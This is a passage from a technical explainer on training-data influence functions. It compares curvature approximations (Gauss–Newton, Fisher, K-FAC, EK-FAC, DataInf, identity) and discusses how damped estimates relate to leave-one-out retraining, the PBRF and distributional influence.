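At a = b = 0.5, the Hessian needs λ above 0.25 to become positive definite, while any positive λ is enough for G. But dropping R also removes the Hessian's positive curvature of 0.75 along (1, −1).

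### When dropping the residual is harmless

R is small when the network fits every training example closely, because each g is then close to zero. A minimum does not guarantee this, since only the average of Jᵀg has to be zero there. The argument works better for squared error, where H_y is constant, than for cross-entropy. If a binary classifier gives the correct label probability p, g has size 1 − p and H_y is p(1 − p), so both vanish at the same rate as p approaches 1. Even so, *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec et al., 2025) found that the residual's share of the Hessian fell sharply as small classifiers trained, then levelled off, and that the share was larger in deeper networks.

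R is also small when the outputs are nearly linear in the parameters, as in very wide networks. In logistic regression the outputs are exactly linear, so H = G even when the model fits badly.

Away from the kinks, a ReLU network's output is linear in the weights of any one layer when the other layers stay fixed. The blocks of R that belong to a single layer are therefore zero, so R contains only curvature between layers. A method that ignores curvature between layers gets the same matrix from G as from H.

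### Why G still needs damping

Most of G's eigenvalues are zero in a large network. Each training example adds a matrix whose rank is at most the number of outputs, so 50,000 images in ten classes give G a rank of at most 500,000, far below the 28 million parameters of VGG11. G therefore has no inverse without damping, and with a tiny λ the inverse still gives the flat directions enormous weight.

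*Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped inverse as reducing the weight of directions in which small changes would strongly alter the model's predictions.

### G as a Fisher matrix

For classifiers and language models, one can estimate G from gradients alone. Draw a label from the model's own predicted probabilities, compute the gradient of the loss for that label, and average the product of this gradient with its transpose over many inputs and draws. This average is the Fisher information matrix. In a binary classifier, the gradient with respect to the output is p − 1 for a positive label, which comes up with probability p, and p for a negative one. Its mean square is

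p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p),

which is exactly H_y. The Fisher matrix therefore equals G, and the same holds for a softmax with cross-entropy.

The empirical Fisher matrix uses the actual training labels instead of sampled ones. It and G both equal 0.16 in the ten-label example, because the model's probabilities match the label frequencies, but they can differ greatly in a network that has nearly memorised its data. An example whose label has probability 0.99 gets a weight of 0.0099 in G and 0.0001 in the empirical Fisher. A mislabelled example whose label has probability 0.01 also gets 0.0099 in G, but 0.98 in the empirical Fisher. A few badly fitted examples can therefore dominate the empirical Fisher. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) sample the labels for this reason in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*.

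The empirical Fisher is also a Gauss–Newton matrix, but with the probability of the correct label as the network's output instead of the logits. G therefore depends on how we split the computation into network and loss, a choice that comes up again with diffusion models.

### K-FAC and EK-FAC

G is still far too large to store. A GPT-2 small layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs has 2.4 million weights, so its block of G has 5.6 trillion entries. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which Martens and Grosse introduced in 2015 to speed up training, makes two simplifications.

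The approximation first drops the curvature terms between layers, so that one can invert each layer's block separately. In the two-weight network at a = b = 1, this replaces the curvatures 2 and 0 with 1 and 1. It therefore assigns a curvature of 1 to moving the weights by equal amounts in opposite directions, even though this does not change the output to first order.

The other simplification applies within a layer. The gradient for the layer's weights is the outer product of its input activations a and the gradient δ with respect to its outputs. The exact block is therefore the average of aaᵀ ⊗ δδᵀ, where the Kronecker product ⊗ multiplies each entry of the first matrix by the whole of the second. K-FAC averages the two factors separately:

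G_layer ≈ A ⊗ S, where A is the average of aaᵀ and S the average of δδᵀ.

The two factors for the GPT-2 layer have 10 million entries in total. The inverse of A ⊗ S is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹, so applying it to a gradient written as a matrix V means computing S⁻¹VA⁻¹.

Separate averages lose any dependence between a and δ. If a and δ are both 1 on one example in ten and both 0 otherwise, the true curvature for the weight is 0.1, but K-FAC gives 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. This makes the undamped influence along that weight ten times too large.

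EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version that George and colleagues introduced in 2018, fixes this error. It keeps the eigenvectors of A ⊗ S but replaces each eigenvalue with the measured mean square of the gradients along that eigenvector, which is 0.1 in the example. Applying the damped inverse means rotating a gradient into the eigenvectors' coordinates, dividing each component by its eigenvalue plus λ, and rotating back. Because the eigenvectors are unchanged, EK-FAC still misses any curvature that couples them.

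### EK-FAC on language models

Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to compute influence scores for language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Language models require an extra approximation because the gradient of a text is a sum over its tokens. The curvature from 512 tokens is 512 times that from one token if their gradients are independent, but 512² times if they are identical. Grosse and colleagues fit A and S as if the tokens were independent, then measured the corrected eigenvalues with the summed gradients, so the eigenvalues, unlike A and S, account for the dependence.

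They also leave out the attention layers and compute scores only for the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of the parameters. EK-FAC would store 5.25 numbers per weight for the GPT-2 layer above. For the largest models, they save memory by splitting each layer's matrix into smaller blocks. They set λ for each layer to a tenth of that layer's mean eigenvalue.

They checked the approximation by comparing scores with the PBRF, which damped scores approximate, on small regression and image tasks and on a language model with 810 million parameters. EK-FAC scores agreed with the PBRF about as well as LiSSA scores did, and both agreed with it better than gradient dot products. EK-FAC was also orders of magnitude faster for several queries, because LiSSA has to start again for each one. This test validates the matrix approximation but doesn't show whether the scores agree with retraining.

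Because the matrix has no terms between layers, each influence score is a sum of one contribution per layer. On average, influence was spread about evenly over the layers, which is another reason to doubt scores computed from the last layer alone.

The largest remaining computation is the gradient for every training text. Grosse and colleagues reuse each training gradient across queries by holding many compressed query gradients in memory. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) instead projects the training gradients with the help of EK-FAC and stores one bit per coordinate.

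More computation cannot make EK-FAC more accurate, but a solver that uses the full G can build on it. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a solver, ASTRA. It takes steps like LiSSA's but multiplies each one by the damped EK-FAC inverse, which makes progress in steep and flat directions more even. When ASTRA starts from zero with a step size of 1 and equal damping, its first step gives the EK-FAC estimate, and later steps correct it. ASTRA needs hundreds of iterations, while LiSSA can need thousands.

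ASTRA reached an LDS of about 0.5 in many settings. On a convolutional network, ASTRA averaged over several trained models reached 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. Some of that gain comes from averaging, but the paper reports that averaging helps much more when the inverse is accurate.

### Projection onto leading eigenvectors

*Scaling Up Influence Functions* (Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues, 2021) keeps the Hessian but uses only a few of its eigenvectors. Its method, based on Arnoldi iteration, has four steps.

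1. Start from a random vector and multiply it by H repeatedly, typically 200 times, making each new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones.
2. Express H in terms of these vectors, which gives a small matrix, and find its eigenvalues and eigenvectors.
3. Keep the 10 to 100 eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value.
4. Project the gradients onto these eigenvectors and divide each component by its eigenvalue.

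Keeping only the eigenvalues largest in absolute value does not automatically remove the negative ones, since a negative eigenvalue can be among the largest. Schioppa and colleagues had to drop the negative eigenvalues explicitly when fine-tuning left a 300-million-parameter image model at a saddle point.

The projection discards every direction with low curvature. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that these directions have the most weight in the inverse. In the earlier example with eigenvalues 2 and 0.5 and gradient components of 1, keeping only the first eigenvector leaves 0.5 of a total of 2.5. Schioppa and colleagues prove that the projected quadratic stays close to the original, but the minima of two close quadratics can still be far apart.

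Their better argument is that the low-curvature directions can add more noise than information. If the estimate of H contains random error, the variance of the result along an eigenvector grows as 1/μ², where μ is the eigenvalue. They also tried keeping the directions with the largest weights in the inverse, and this did worse. On a network with about 3,000 parameters, the projection found mislabelled images better than the exact Hessian did, probably because the exact inverse includes eigenvalues close to zero.

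In ASTRA's experiments, by contrast, low-curvature directions were essential for a high LDS. The two results are compatible because ASTRA damps G, which limits the weight of those directions, and because finding mislabelled data does not require predicting the effects of retraining.

Schioppa and colleagues' results show that curvature matters more for some tasks than for others. On a digit classifier with 800,000 parameters, projecting onto 100 eigenvectors found mislabelled images with an average precision of 93%, compared with 94% for 100 random directions, which use no curvature information. On a translation model, 20 eigenvectors found corrupted sentence pairs with an average precision of 54%, compared with 28% for random directions. They also filtered 100 million noisy sentence pairs down to the 10% with the lowest self-influence. Training on these gave a BLEU score (a measure of translation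 quality) of 30.8, compared with 28.6 for the random-direction filter and 17.8 for training on all the data.

### DataInf

LoRA fine-tuning freezes a model's weights and trains small low-rank matrices added to them, so each layer has few trainable parameters. Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DataInf*, give a formula for this case that needs no iteration. They start from the damped empirical Fisher matrix, one layer at a time, and exchange the inverse and the average:

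((1/n) Σᵢ ∇ℓᵢ∇ℓᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹ ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ (∇ℓᵢ∇ℓᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹.

The Sherman–Morrison formula then gives each inverse on the right, and their average is

(1/λ)(I − M), where M = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ℓᵢ∇ℓᵢᵀ / (λ + ‖∇ℓᵢ‖²).

The exchange discards most of the information about how different examples' gradients combine. The eigenvalues of M sum to less than 1, so in each layer the correction can cancel at most the equivalent of one direction, and all the others keep a weight close to 1/λ. DataInf is thus a gradient dot product with a correction for what most examples' gradients have in common. If 100 examples have perpendicular gradients of length 1 and λ = 0.01, the correct weight along each gradient is 50, but DataInf gives 99, and ignoring the curvature gives 100. If all the gradients are identical, the exchange is exact.

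Kwon and colleagues prove an error bound for DataInf that grows with the square of the number of parameters in a layer, so they recommend the method for LoRA. On RoBERTa, a language model, fine-tuned with rank-1 LoRA on the MRPC paraphrase dataset, DataInf's scores correlated at 0.64 with those from the exact inverse. Gradient dot products reached 0.50 and LiSSA 0.45, although LiSSA had only ten iterations. DataInf's correlation generally fell as the rank rose. Computing 4,500 scores on another dataset took 13 seconds with DataInf and 11,279 with the exact inverse. None of these comparisons involves retraining, and the exact scores also rely on the empirical Fisher.

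### Which simplification costs the most accuracy

Hong and colleagues tested these simplifications one by one on networks small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. They trained multilayer perceptrons on 1,617 images of digits, 8 by 8 pixels each, and varied the training time, depth and width. For each setting, they computed the LDS from 5,000 retrained models, using 50 seeds for each of 100 random halves of the data. Instead of damping, they ignored eigenvalues smaller than 0.0001 in absolute value.

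In nearly every case, the exact Hessian did at least as well as G, followed by G with layer blocks only, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC. The table gives each step's share of the total fall in LDS from the exact Hessian to K-FAC. The three training times are for networks with eight layers of 16 units. The last two columns are averages over all eight settings, one for the LDS and one for the error in the inverse matrix.

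| Step | 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs | Average share of LDS loss | Average share of matrix error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to G | 72% | 19% | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| G to layer blocks | 13% | 26% | 47% | 29% | 13% |
| Layer blocks to EK-FAC | −2% | 30% | 9% | 15% | 31% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 18% | 24% | 39% | 31% | 53% |

The abstract attributes most of the matrix error and most of the lost accuracy to K-FAC's eigenvalues. The table supports this for the matrix error, but on average no single step accounts for most of the drop in LDS. K-FAC's eigenvalues and the missing curvature between layers each lower LDS by about the same amount.

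Dropping R accounts for very little of the matrix error but nearly a quarter of the LDS loss, and almost three quarters of that loss after only 10 epochs. This is surprising because Hong and colleagues kept the Hessian's negative eigenvalues unless they were tiny. In a barely trained network, the residual evidently contains useful information as well as the negative curvature that makes inversion unstable. By 1,000 epochs the methods' scores had become similar, so the 47% of the loss due to layer blocks is a large share of a much smaller total.

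These networks are tiny, and damping could hide some of the differences. On language models, Sindlinger and colleagues saw no clear benefit from correcting K-FAC's eigenvalues. A better matrix also cannot fix every problem. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found poor results in most settings. They blame errors in the inverse, but also uncertain convergence and a weak link between parameter changes and behaviour.

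### Replacing the inverse with the identity

Yang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions*, drop the Hessian entirely. Their score is ∇fᵀ∇ℓ, the dot product of the two gradients, where f is the total loss on a validation set. They argue that a small λ may not make a deep network's Hessian invertible, while a large one makes the inverse close to a multiple of the identity anyway. Approximate inverses can also be unstable, with errors that are hard to measure. The dot product may misestimate the size of an example's effect, but they expect it to show whether the example helps or harms, which is usually enough for cleaning data. They warn that it can fail in an undertrained network, whose gradients are noisy.

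The argument about λ applies more to H than to G, because any positive λ makes G + λI invertible. The argument about approximation errors applies to both.

The main test used images with labelling errors made by human annotators. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-34 image classifier, removed the 5% of training images with the worst scores, and retrained. The table shows test accuracy in per cent. The first three columns are for versions of CIFAR-10 in which 9%, 17% and 40% of the labels are wrong.

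| Method | 9% wrong | 17% wrong | 40% wrong | CIFAR-100N | Animal-10N | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 91.62 | 90.25 | 85.66 | 56.41 | 80.54 | 80.90 |
| EK-FAC | 91.76 | 90.47 | 83.25 | 59.91 | 80.89 | 81.26 |
| DataInf | 91.88 | 90.79 | 86.22 | 58.40 | 81.60 | 81.78 |
| LiSSA | 92.13 | 90.98 | 85.97 | 59.24 | 81.93 | 82.05 |
| Dot product | 92.42 | 90.82 | 86.31 | 60.59 | 81.19 | 82.27 |
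| Dot product, averaged over five dropout versions | 92.26 | 91.28 | 86.50 | 62.25 | 82.35 | 82.93 |

The single dot product beat LiSSA by only 0.2 points on average and did worse on two of the five datasets. With an MLP-Mixer, a different kind of image network, the dot product, LiSSA and EK-FAC were within 0.1 points of one another. The evidence therefore shows that curvature added little in this task, but not that leaving it out is clearly better.

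The dot product's speed advantage over EK-FAC is also smaller in practice than reported. On CIFAR-10N the dot product took 0.03 seconds and EK-FAC took 22.5, but these times exclude the 65 seconds needed to compute the gradients. When that time is included, EK-FAC takes about a third longer than the dot product.

### How both results can hold

Hong and colleagues measured how well scores predict the outputs of retrained models, whereas Yang and colleagues only needed to find a bad 5% of the data. Suppose ∇f is (1, 1) and the damped curvatures in the two directions are 2 and 0.1. A mislabelled example with gradient (−4, −4) has a dot product with ∇f of −8, or −42 if each term is divided by its curvature, and ranks last either way. Two ordinary examples with gradients (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.6) have dot products of 1.2 and 0.8, but dividing by curvature changes these to 2.5 and 6.1, which reverses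 their order. The reversal matters for predicting the effect of removing a random half of the data, but not for deciding which example to delete.

Hong and colleagues also did not compare their approximations with the identity matrix, so their finding that a more accurate matrix gives better scores does not imply that every approximation is better than the identity. Yang and colleagues may have tested EK-FAC where it is particularly weak, because ResNet-34 is a convolutional network and Wang, Nguyen and colleagues report that EK-FAC tends to struggle on those.

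Curvature seems to matter more when the aim is to explain a single output. For the 810-million-parameter language model, the texts that EK-FAC ranked highest shared words with the query, while those with the highest gradient dot products had no noticeable connection to it. Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B-chat on ten types of maths problem, with 90 training examples of each. Of the 90 examples ranked most helpful for a test problem, an average of 26% were of the same type as the problem when ranked by dot products, compared with 99.9% when ranked by DataInf.

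## What a damped estimate predicts, compared with retraining

A more accurate curvature matrix brings an influence score closer to what the formula estimates, but that may differ from the result of leave-one-out retraining. Doubts that the two match grew after Basu and colleagues concluded that influence scores in deep networks are fragile.

### The evidence for fragility

Their most controlled experiment used the Iris flower dataset and networks small enough to invert the Hessian exactly, so errors in the inverse could not explain the results. They trained each network for 60,000 steps, removed one training example at a time, and retrained from the trained parameters for 7,500 steps. For the test flower with the highest loss, they compared predicted and actual changes over the most influential sixth of the training examples.

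Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the rank correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Adding layers also lowered it, and it had dropped considerably by a depth of eight. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian rose with depth, and Basu and colleagues suspect that this higher curvature makes the approximation worse. Removing weight decay had a similar effect on the correlation, as described in the section on damping.

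The next tests used larger image classifiers and the 40 most influential training images for each test image. The table gives rank correlations for the test image with the highest loss and for one with a median loss. The "No decay" results are for the highest-loss image when the model is trained without weight decay.

| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | MNIST, no decay | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss | CIFAR-10, no decay |
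|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.35 | – | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The small CNN has 2,600 parameters and LeNet has 44,000. Correlations generally fall as the networks get larger. Weight decay has no consistent effect, and on CIFAR-10, VGG13 and ResNet18 had higher correlations without it. Each correlation comes from one test image and 40 training images, so differences of 0.1 or 0.2 mean little.

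On ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million images, the correlations for two test images were below 0.15. As a control, Basu and colleagues trained the original ResNet-50 for two more epochs without removing any images, and the loss on one of the two test images fell by 0.679. Continued training could therefore change the loss by more than removing an image did, so the retrained models were a poor standard for judging the scores.

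### Objections to how fragility was measured

Epifano and colleagues argue that the tests may be flawed, rather than the scores. Their repeated runs of the Iris experiment showed no significant effect of width or depth. The largest eigenvalue rose with network size, as Basu and colleagues had found, but the correlations did not fall as it rose.

Epifano and colleagues computed gradients only for the last layer and retrained only that layer. With the other layers frozen, the problem is a logistic regression on embeddings, which is convex however deep the network is. Their result shows that depth does little harm to last-layer scores, but it is a weaker rebuttal than it looks because Basu and colleagues were testing scores for the whole network.

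Their objection to rank correlation is sounder. They show two networks where the predicted and actual changes have a rank correlation of about 0.85. The predictions closely follow the actual changes in one network, but their sizes are badly wrong in the other. Rank correlation can't distinguish these cases, although Basu and colleagues also reported Pearson correlations.

They also question retraining from the trained parameters. On Iris, the test loss settled smoothly during retraining. On MNIST, it jumped sharply even for a small fully connected network, which suggests the network was leaving its original minimum. If so, the retrained model is no longer at the nearby minimum that the formula describes.

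Epifano and colleagues still found poor correlations for LeNet and VGG13. They conclude that the existing tests do not prove the scores wrong. But a flawed test does not show that the scores are right either, and the study does not identify where the test fails.

### Five sources of disagreement

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) divide the difference between retraining and a damped influence estimate into five parts. They start from a model retrained from scratch and change one thing at a time until they reach the estimate.

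1. The **warm-start gap** is the difference between retraining from the original random initialisation and retraining from the trained parameters.
2. The **proximity gap** comes from adding the penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖² to warm-start retraining, where θₛ are the trained parameters. This is the penalty that damping implies.
3. The **non-convergence gap** comes from replacing the training loss with one that θₛ already minimises, so that retraining no longer includes progress the network would have made anyway.
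4. The **linearisation error** comes from replacing the network's outputs with linear functions of the parameters and the loss with a quadratic.
5. The **solver error** comes from computing the inverse-Hessian-vector product approximately, for example with LiSSA.

Bae and colleagues call the first three "gaps" because each is a difference between two questions about removing an example. Only linearisation and the solver introduce errors in the answer to either question.

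### The proximal Bregman response function

After the first three changes, what remains is the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. Let ŷᵢ(θ) be the network's outputs on training input i, and let ℓᵢ(ŷ) be the loss of outputs ŷ against that example's label. The PBRF is the set of parameters that minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ Dᵢ(ŷᵢ(θ), ŷᵢ(θₛ)) − (1/n) ℓ(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖²,

where the Bregman divergence is

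Dᵢ(ŷ, ŷₛ) = ℓᵢ(ŷ) − ℓᵢ(ŷₛ) − ∇ℓᵢ(ŷₛ)ᵀ(ŷ − ŷₛ).

The divergence measures how far the loss lies above its tangent at the old outputs. It equals ½(ŷ − ŷₛ)² for the squared error ½(ŷ − y)², and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predicted probabilities for cross-entropy. The label cancels in both cases, so the first term penalises any change in the predictions, even one that corrects a mistake. This term is zero at θₛ, so θₛ is a minimum even if training stopped early.

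The second term rewards a higher loss on z, to undo what the network learned from z. The first term also includes z, and when we combine the two, the curved parts of the loss on z cancel. This leaves a constant push on the network's output for z, in the direction that raises the loss. The third term keeps the parameters close to θₛ.

To see the connection with influence scores, take the second derivative of the first term at θₛ. The residual part of the Hessian, R, vanishes because the divergence has zero gradient in the outputs there. Only the Gauss–Newton Hessian G is left, so to first order the parameters move by

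(1/n)(G + λI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θₛ).

This is the damped estimate from the previous sections. It doesn't require the training loss to be convex in the parameters or the network to be fully trained, as long as the loss is convex in the network's outputs. Replacing H with G is an approximation when predicting the result of retraining, but it introduces no first-order error when predicting the PBRF.

### The ten labels, stopped early

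The ten-label model from the first section shows how much these quantities can differ. Suppose training stops at p = 0.7, where θ = 0.847, instead of continuing to p = 0.8, where θ = 1.386. The table gives the change in θ after removing one of the two negative labels.

| Quantity | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-start retraining to the minimum | 1.232 | 1.232 |
| The same with the proximity penalty | 1.113 | 0.648 |
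| PBRF | 0.381 | 0.251 |
| Influence estimate | 0.318 | 0.226 |

This model is convex and has one parameter, so the warm-start gap and the solver error are both zero. Of the 1.232 change from retraining, 0.539 is progress that training on all ten labels would have made anyway.

Removing a positive label should lower θ, but retraining without it raises θ by 0.405, because the unfinished training has a larger effect than the removal. Without damping, the PBRF gives a change of −0.154 and the influence estimate gives −0.143, so both have the right sign.

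In the table, raising λ from 0.01 to 0.1 reduces the linearisation error from 0.063 to 0.025, because the linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter step. But it also increases the proximity gap from 0.119 to 0.584. Bae and colleagues found the same pattern in a multilayer perceptron, where stronger damping also reduced the solver error because the linear system became easier to solve. A larger λ can therefore improve agreement with the PBRF while moving the PBRF further from retraining.

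### Measurements on networks

Bae and colleagues trained each network on its full training set, then deleted a random training example and retrained, repeating this for 20 different examples. Cold-start runs used the original initialisation and, at first, the original batch order. Warm-start and PBRF runs started from θₛ and lasted half as long as the original training. The damping λ was 0.01 for the language model and 0.001 for the other networks.

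They measured each gap as the average distance between two models' outputs on the training set.

| Model and dataset | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Cancer | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Multilayer perceptron, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
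| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Two-layer transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

The first three columns account for nearly all the disagreement. The last two are small in absolute terms, but this does not show that the estimates are accurate. Removing one example barely changes the PBRF's outputs, so even an estimate of no change could have a small error.

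Correlations are a better test because they measure how well an estimate distinguishes one deletion from another. The next table compares the predicted change in test loss with the change under each kind of retraining, for networks trained on a tenth of MNIST. Each cell gives the Pearson correlation, then the rank correlation.

| Network | PBRF | Warm start | Cold start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.22 / 0.35 | −0.55 / 0.01 |
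| LeNet | 0.93 / 0.52 | 0.32 / 0.25 | −0.19 / 0.12 |
| AlexNet | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.51 / 0.58 | −0.16 / −0.08 |
| VGG13 | 0.98 / 0.77 | −0.28 / −0.51 | 0.45 / −0.07 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.81 / 0.76 | 0.02 / 0.09 | 0.09 / −0.06 |

The scores agree strongly with the PBRF, though the rank correlation is weaker for LeNet, where a few large effects probably account for much of the Pearson correlation of 0.93. The retraining columns are noisy. With 20 deletions, two unrelated quantities will have a Pearson correlation beyond ±0.44 about one time in twenty. An appendix to the paper also gives a correlation of −0.10 instead of −0.55 for the multilayer perceptron against cold-start retraining. Neither figure suggests that the scores predict the effects of cold-start retraining or shows that they are reliably negatively correlated with them.

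Koh and Liang's correlation of 0.86 with warm-start retraining is much higher, but they removed the 100 examples with the largest predicted influence. Bae and colleagues removed examples at random, and most of those have small effects that are hard to distinguish from noise.

Some of the findings about network size conflict. Bae and colleagues found no strong relationship between depth and any of the five parts, and the linearisation error fell as networks got wider. Basu and colleagues had found lower correlations in wider networks. The decomposition does not explain that result, because their Iris experiment used warm starts, long training and an exact inverse, which should have kept most of the other gaps small. The two studies agree on weight decay, which reduced all five parts in Bae and colleagues' experiments.

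### Is the PBRF the right target?

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions in neural networks accurately estimate the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), rather than the effect of retraining. Their correlations support the claim about accuracy. However, the influence formula is by construction the first-order approximation to the PBRF, so agreement between them shows only that the linearisation and the solver work, not that the PBRF is worth knowing.

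A separate experiment in the same paper is more informative about real training. Bae and colleagues trained two networks further from θₛ, one on all the data and one without the chosen example, then took the difference between them. This cancels most of the progress the two networks share. The table gives Pearson correlations between this difference and influence estimates that used the full Hessian instead of G.

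| Dataset | Warm-start retraining | Difference between two runs | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| MNIST | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.91 |

Much of the apparent mismatch between influence scores and warm-start retraining therefore came from comparing a network that had trained longer with one that hadn't. After correcting for this, the scores are reasonably good at predicting the effect of continuing to train the network without an example, but they may still be poor at predicting a network that was never trained on it.

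The network with one hidden unit from the section on embeddings fits the odd example perfectly, so the PBRF leaves the prediction for (0, 1) at 1. Retraining from u₂ = 0 without that example gives 0 instead. The influence score matches the PBRF exactly, so it captures nothing the network learned from the example.

Some critics think changing the target gives up the main reason for computing influence. Roger (2023), in *If influence functions are not approximating leave-one-out*, asks how the scores are then supposed to help. In a discussion of the LessWrong forum post *Influence functions*, one commenter says that interpreting a model requires the result of leave-one-out retraining and asks why the proximal Bregman objective should matter. According to the reply, retraining from a point near the final model can still reveal something about how the model generalises, though it would miss data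 that caused a phase transition (an abrupt change in the network's behaviour) earlier in training.

That concession seems right to me as a description of the method's limits, but how much it matters depends on the use.

The PBRF is enough for finding mislabelled examples. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of the images in a small MNIST training set, then used the PBRF to rank all the images by each one's effect on its own loss. The top 20% contained over 80% of the mislabelled images, and ranking by influence scores gave similar results. The PBRF is also suitable for finding which examples the current model's answer is most sensitive to.

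Other uses depend on what a newly trained model would do. Someone deciding which data to buy, or how much to pay its owners, needs to know how the model would have turned out without that data. The same question arises in a copyright dispute over whether a model could have produced some output without a particular text. Bae and colleagues list data poisoning among the uses of the PBRF, but it belongs here too, because an attack succeeds only if the model trained on the poisoned data misbehaves. In all these cases, a high score can justify a retraining experiment but can't replace it.

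Roger later commented that EK-FAC might predict retraining after all, citing a reported correlation between predicted and observed behaviour when models train on a random half of the data. The LDS measures this kind of correlation, and it can be well above zero even when the effect of removing a single example is unpredictable.

### Predicting a distribution of retrained models

Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that influence functions can predict retraining, and they want estimates to match the distribution of retrained models rather than a single model. Retraining produces a distribution because the initialisation and the batches are random, and removing an example changes that distribution.

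They define an example's distributional influence as the difference between the distributions of f with and without it. One can measure this difference in several ways:

- **Mean influence** is the difference between the two averages. The LDS tests how well a method ranks subsets by this quantity.
- **Variance influence** is the change in the spread of f across training runs.
- **Wasserstein influence** is the distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, so it reflects changes in both the average and the spread.

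Change in average prediction and Wasserstein influence can pick out different training examples. In a small regression task, removing one training point changed the average prediction the most. Removing its neighbour changed the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run, so the neighbour had the largest Wasserstein influence.

Leave-one-out tests can be noisy. Suppose f has a standard deviation of 1 across seeds and removing an example shifts its average by 0.05. The difference between one training run with the example and one without it would then come almost entirely from the seeds. For the shift to be twice its standard error, one would need about 3,200 runs with the example and 3,200 without it.

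Fixing the seed does not solve the problem, because training can be chaotic and a tiny change in the data can lead to a different region of parameter space. Removing an example also shifts the later ones, so they may appear in different batches.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested this by removing individual examples and retraining with many seeds. They made their predictions by differentiating through the training run, not with influence functions. The correlation between predicted and actual outputs was close to zero for individual models but clear for averages over seeds. On a network predicting concrete strength, these predictions and those from influence functions reached a correlation of about 0.9 late in training. The support for influence functions is therefore indirect and comes from small networks.

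They also give a theoretical argument that does not follow the training run. It assumes that the final parameters follow a Boltzmann distribution, with probability proportional to exp(−βR(θ)), where R is the training loss and a larger β concentrates the distribution more tightly around the lowest losses. As β grows, shifting every sampled model by its influence estimate gives the best approximation, to leading order, to the distribution that results from slightly changing an example's weight. The proof assumes that the example's loss is the same at every global minimum and that the Hessian's nonzero eigenvalues there stay well away from zero.

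The result concerns a slight change in weight, so full removal can behave differently. In the network with one hidden unit, the prediction for the odd example, (0, 1), stays at 1 as long as that example has any weight. Once it is removed, the data no longer determine u₂, which keeps its random initial value. If that value is equally likely to be positive or negative, the average prediction for (0, 1) falls from 1 to 0. The influence estimate is zero for every seed, so averaging over seeds does not correct the error.

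Averaging seems to improve data selection. Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained a Swin vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and removed the 5,000 images that looked most harmful to validation loss. Choosing the images by their average influence over ten models raised test accuracy more, on average, than choosing them separately for each seed. This fits the distributional account, but averaging also reduces ordinary estimation noise, which could explain the gain as well.

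### When the order of the data matters

Averaging over random batch orders makes sense when the order is random. But developers often train large language models on each text only once, and may deliberately train them in stages. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, point out that influence functions give two identical examples the same score even if one was used at the start of training and the other at the end. This is because the formula uses only the final parameters and doesn't account for when each example was used.

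They study what happens if one removes an example from the batch at step t and leaves every other batch as it was. For stochastic gradient descent with learning rate η, the resulting change in f is approximately

η ∇f(θ_T)ᵀ (I − ηH_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − ηH_{t+1}) ∇ℓ(z, θ_t),

where T is the number of training steps and H_k is the Hessian of the loss on batch k. Each later step multiplies the example's effect by another factor. If η times the curvature is 0.001 in some direction, the effect there shrinks to 37% after 1,000 further steps and almost vanishes after 10,000. In a flat direction it doesn't shrink at all.

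A text's influence therefore depends on later data as well as elapsed time. An early text about quantum computing loses more influence if many similar texts follow than if few do, because similar texts add curvature to the loss in the same directions and the model learns much the same thing from them.

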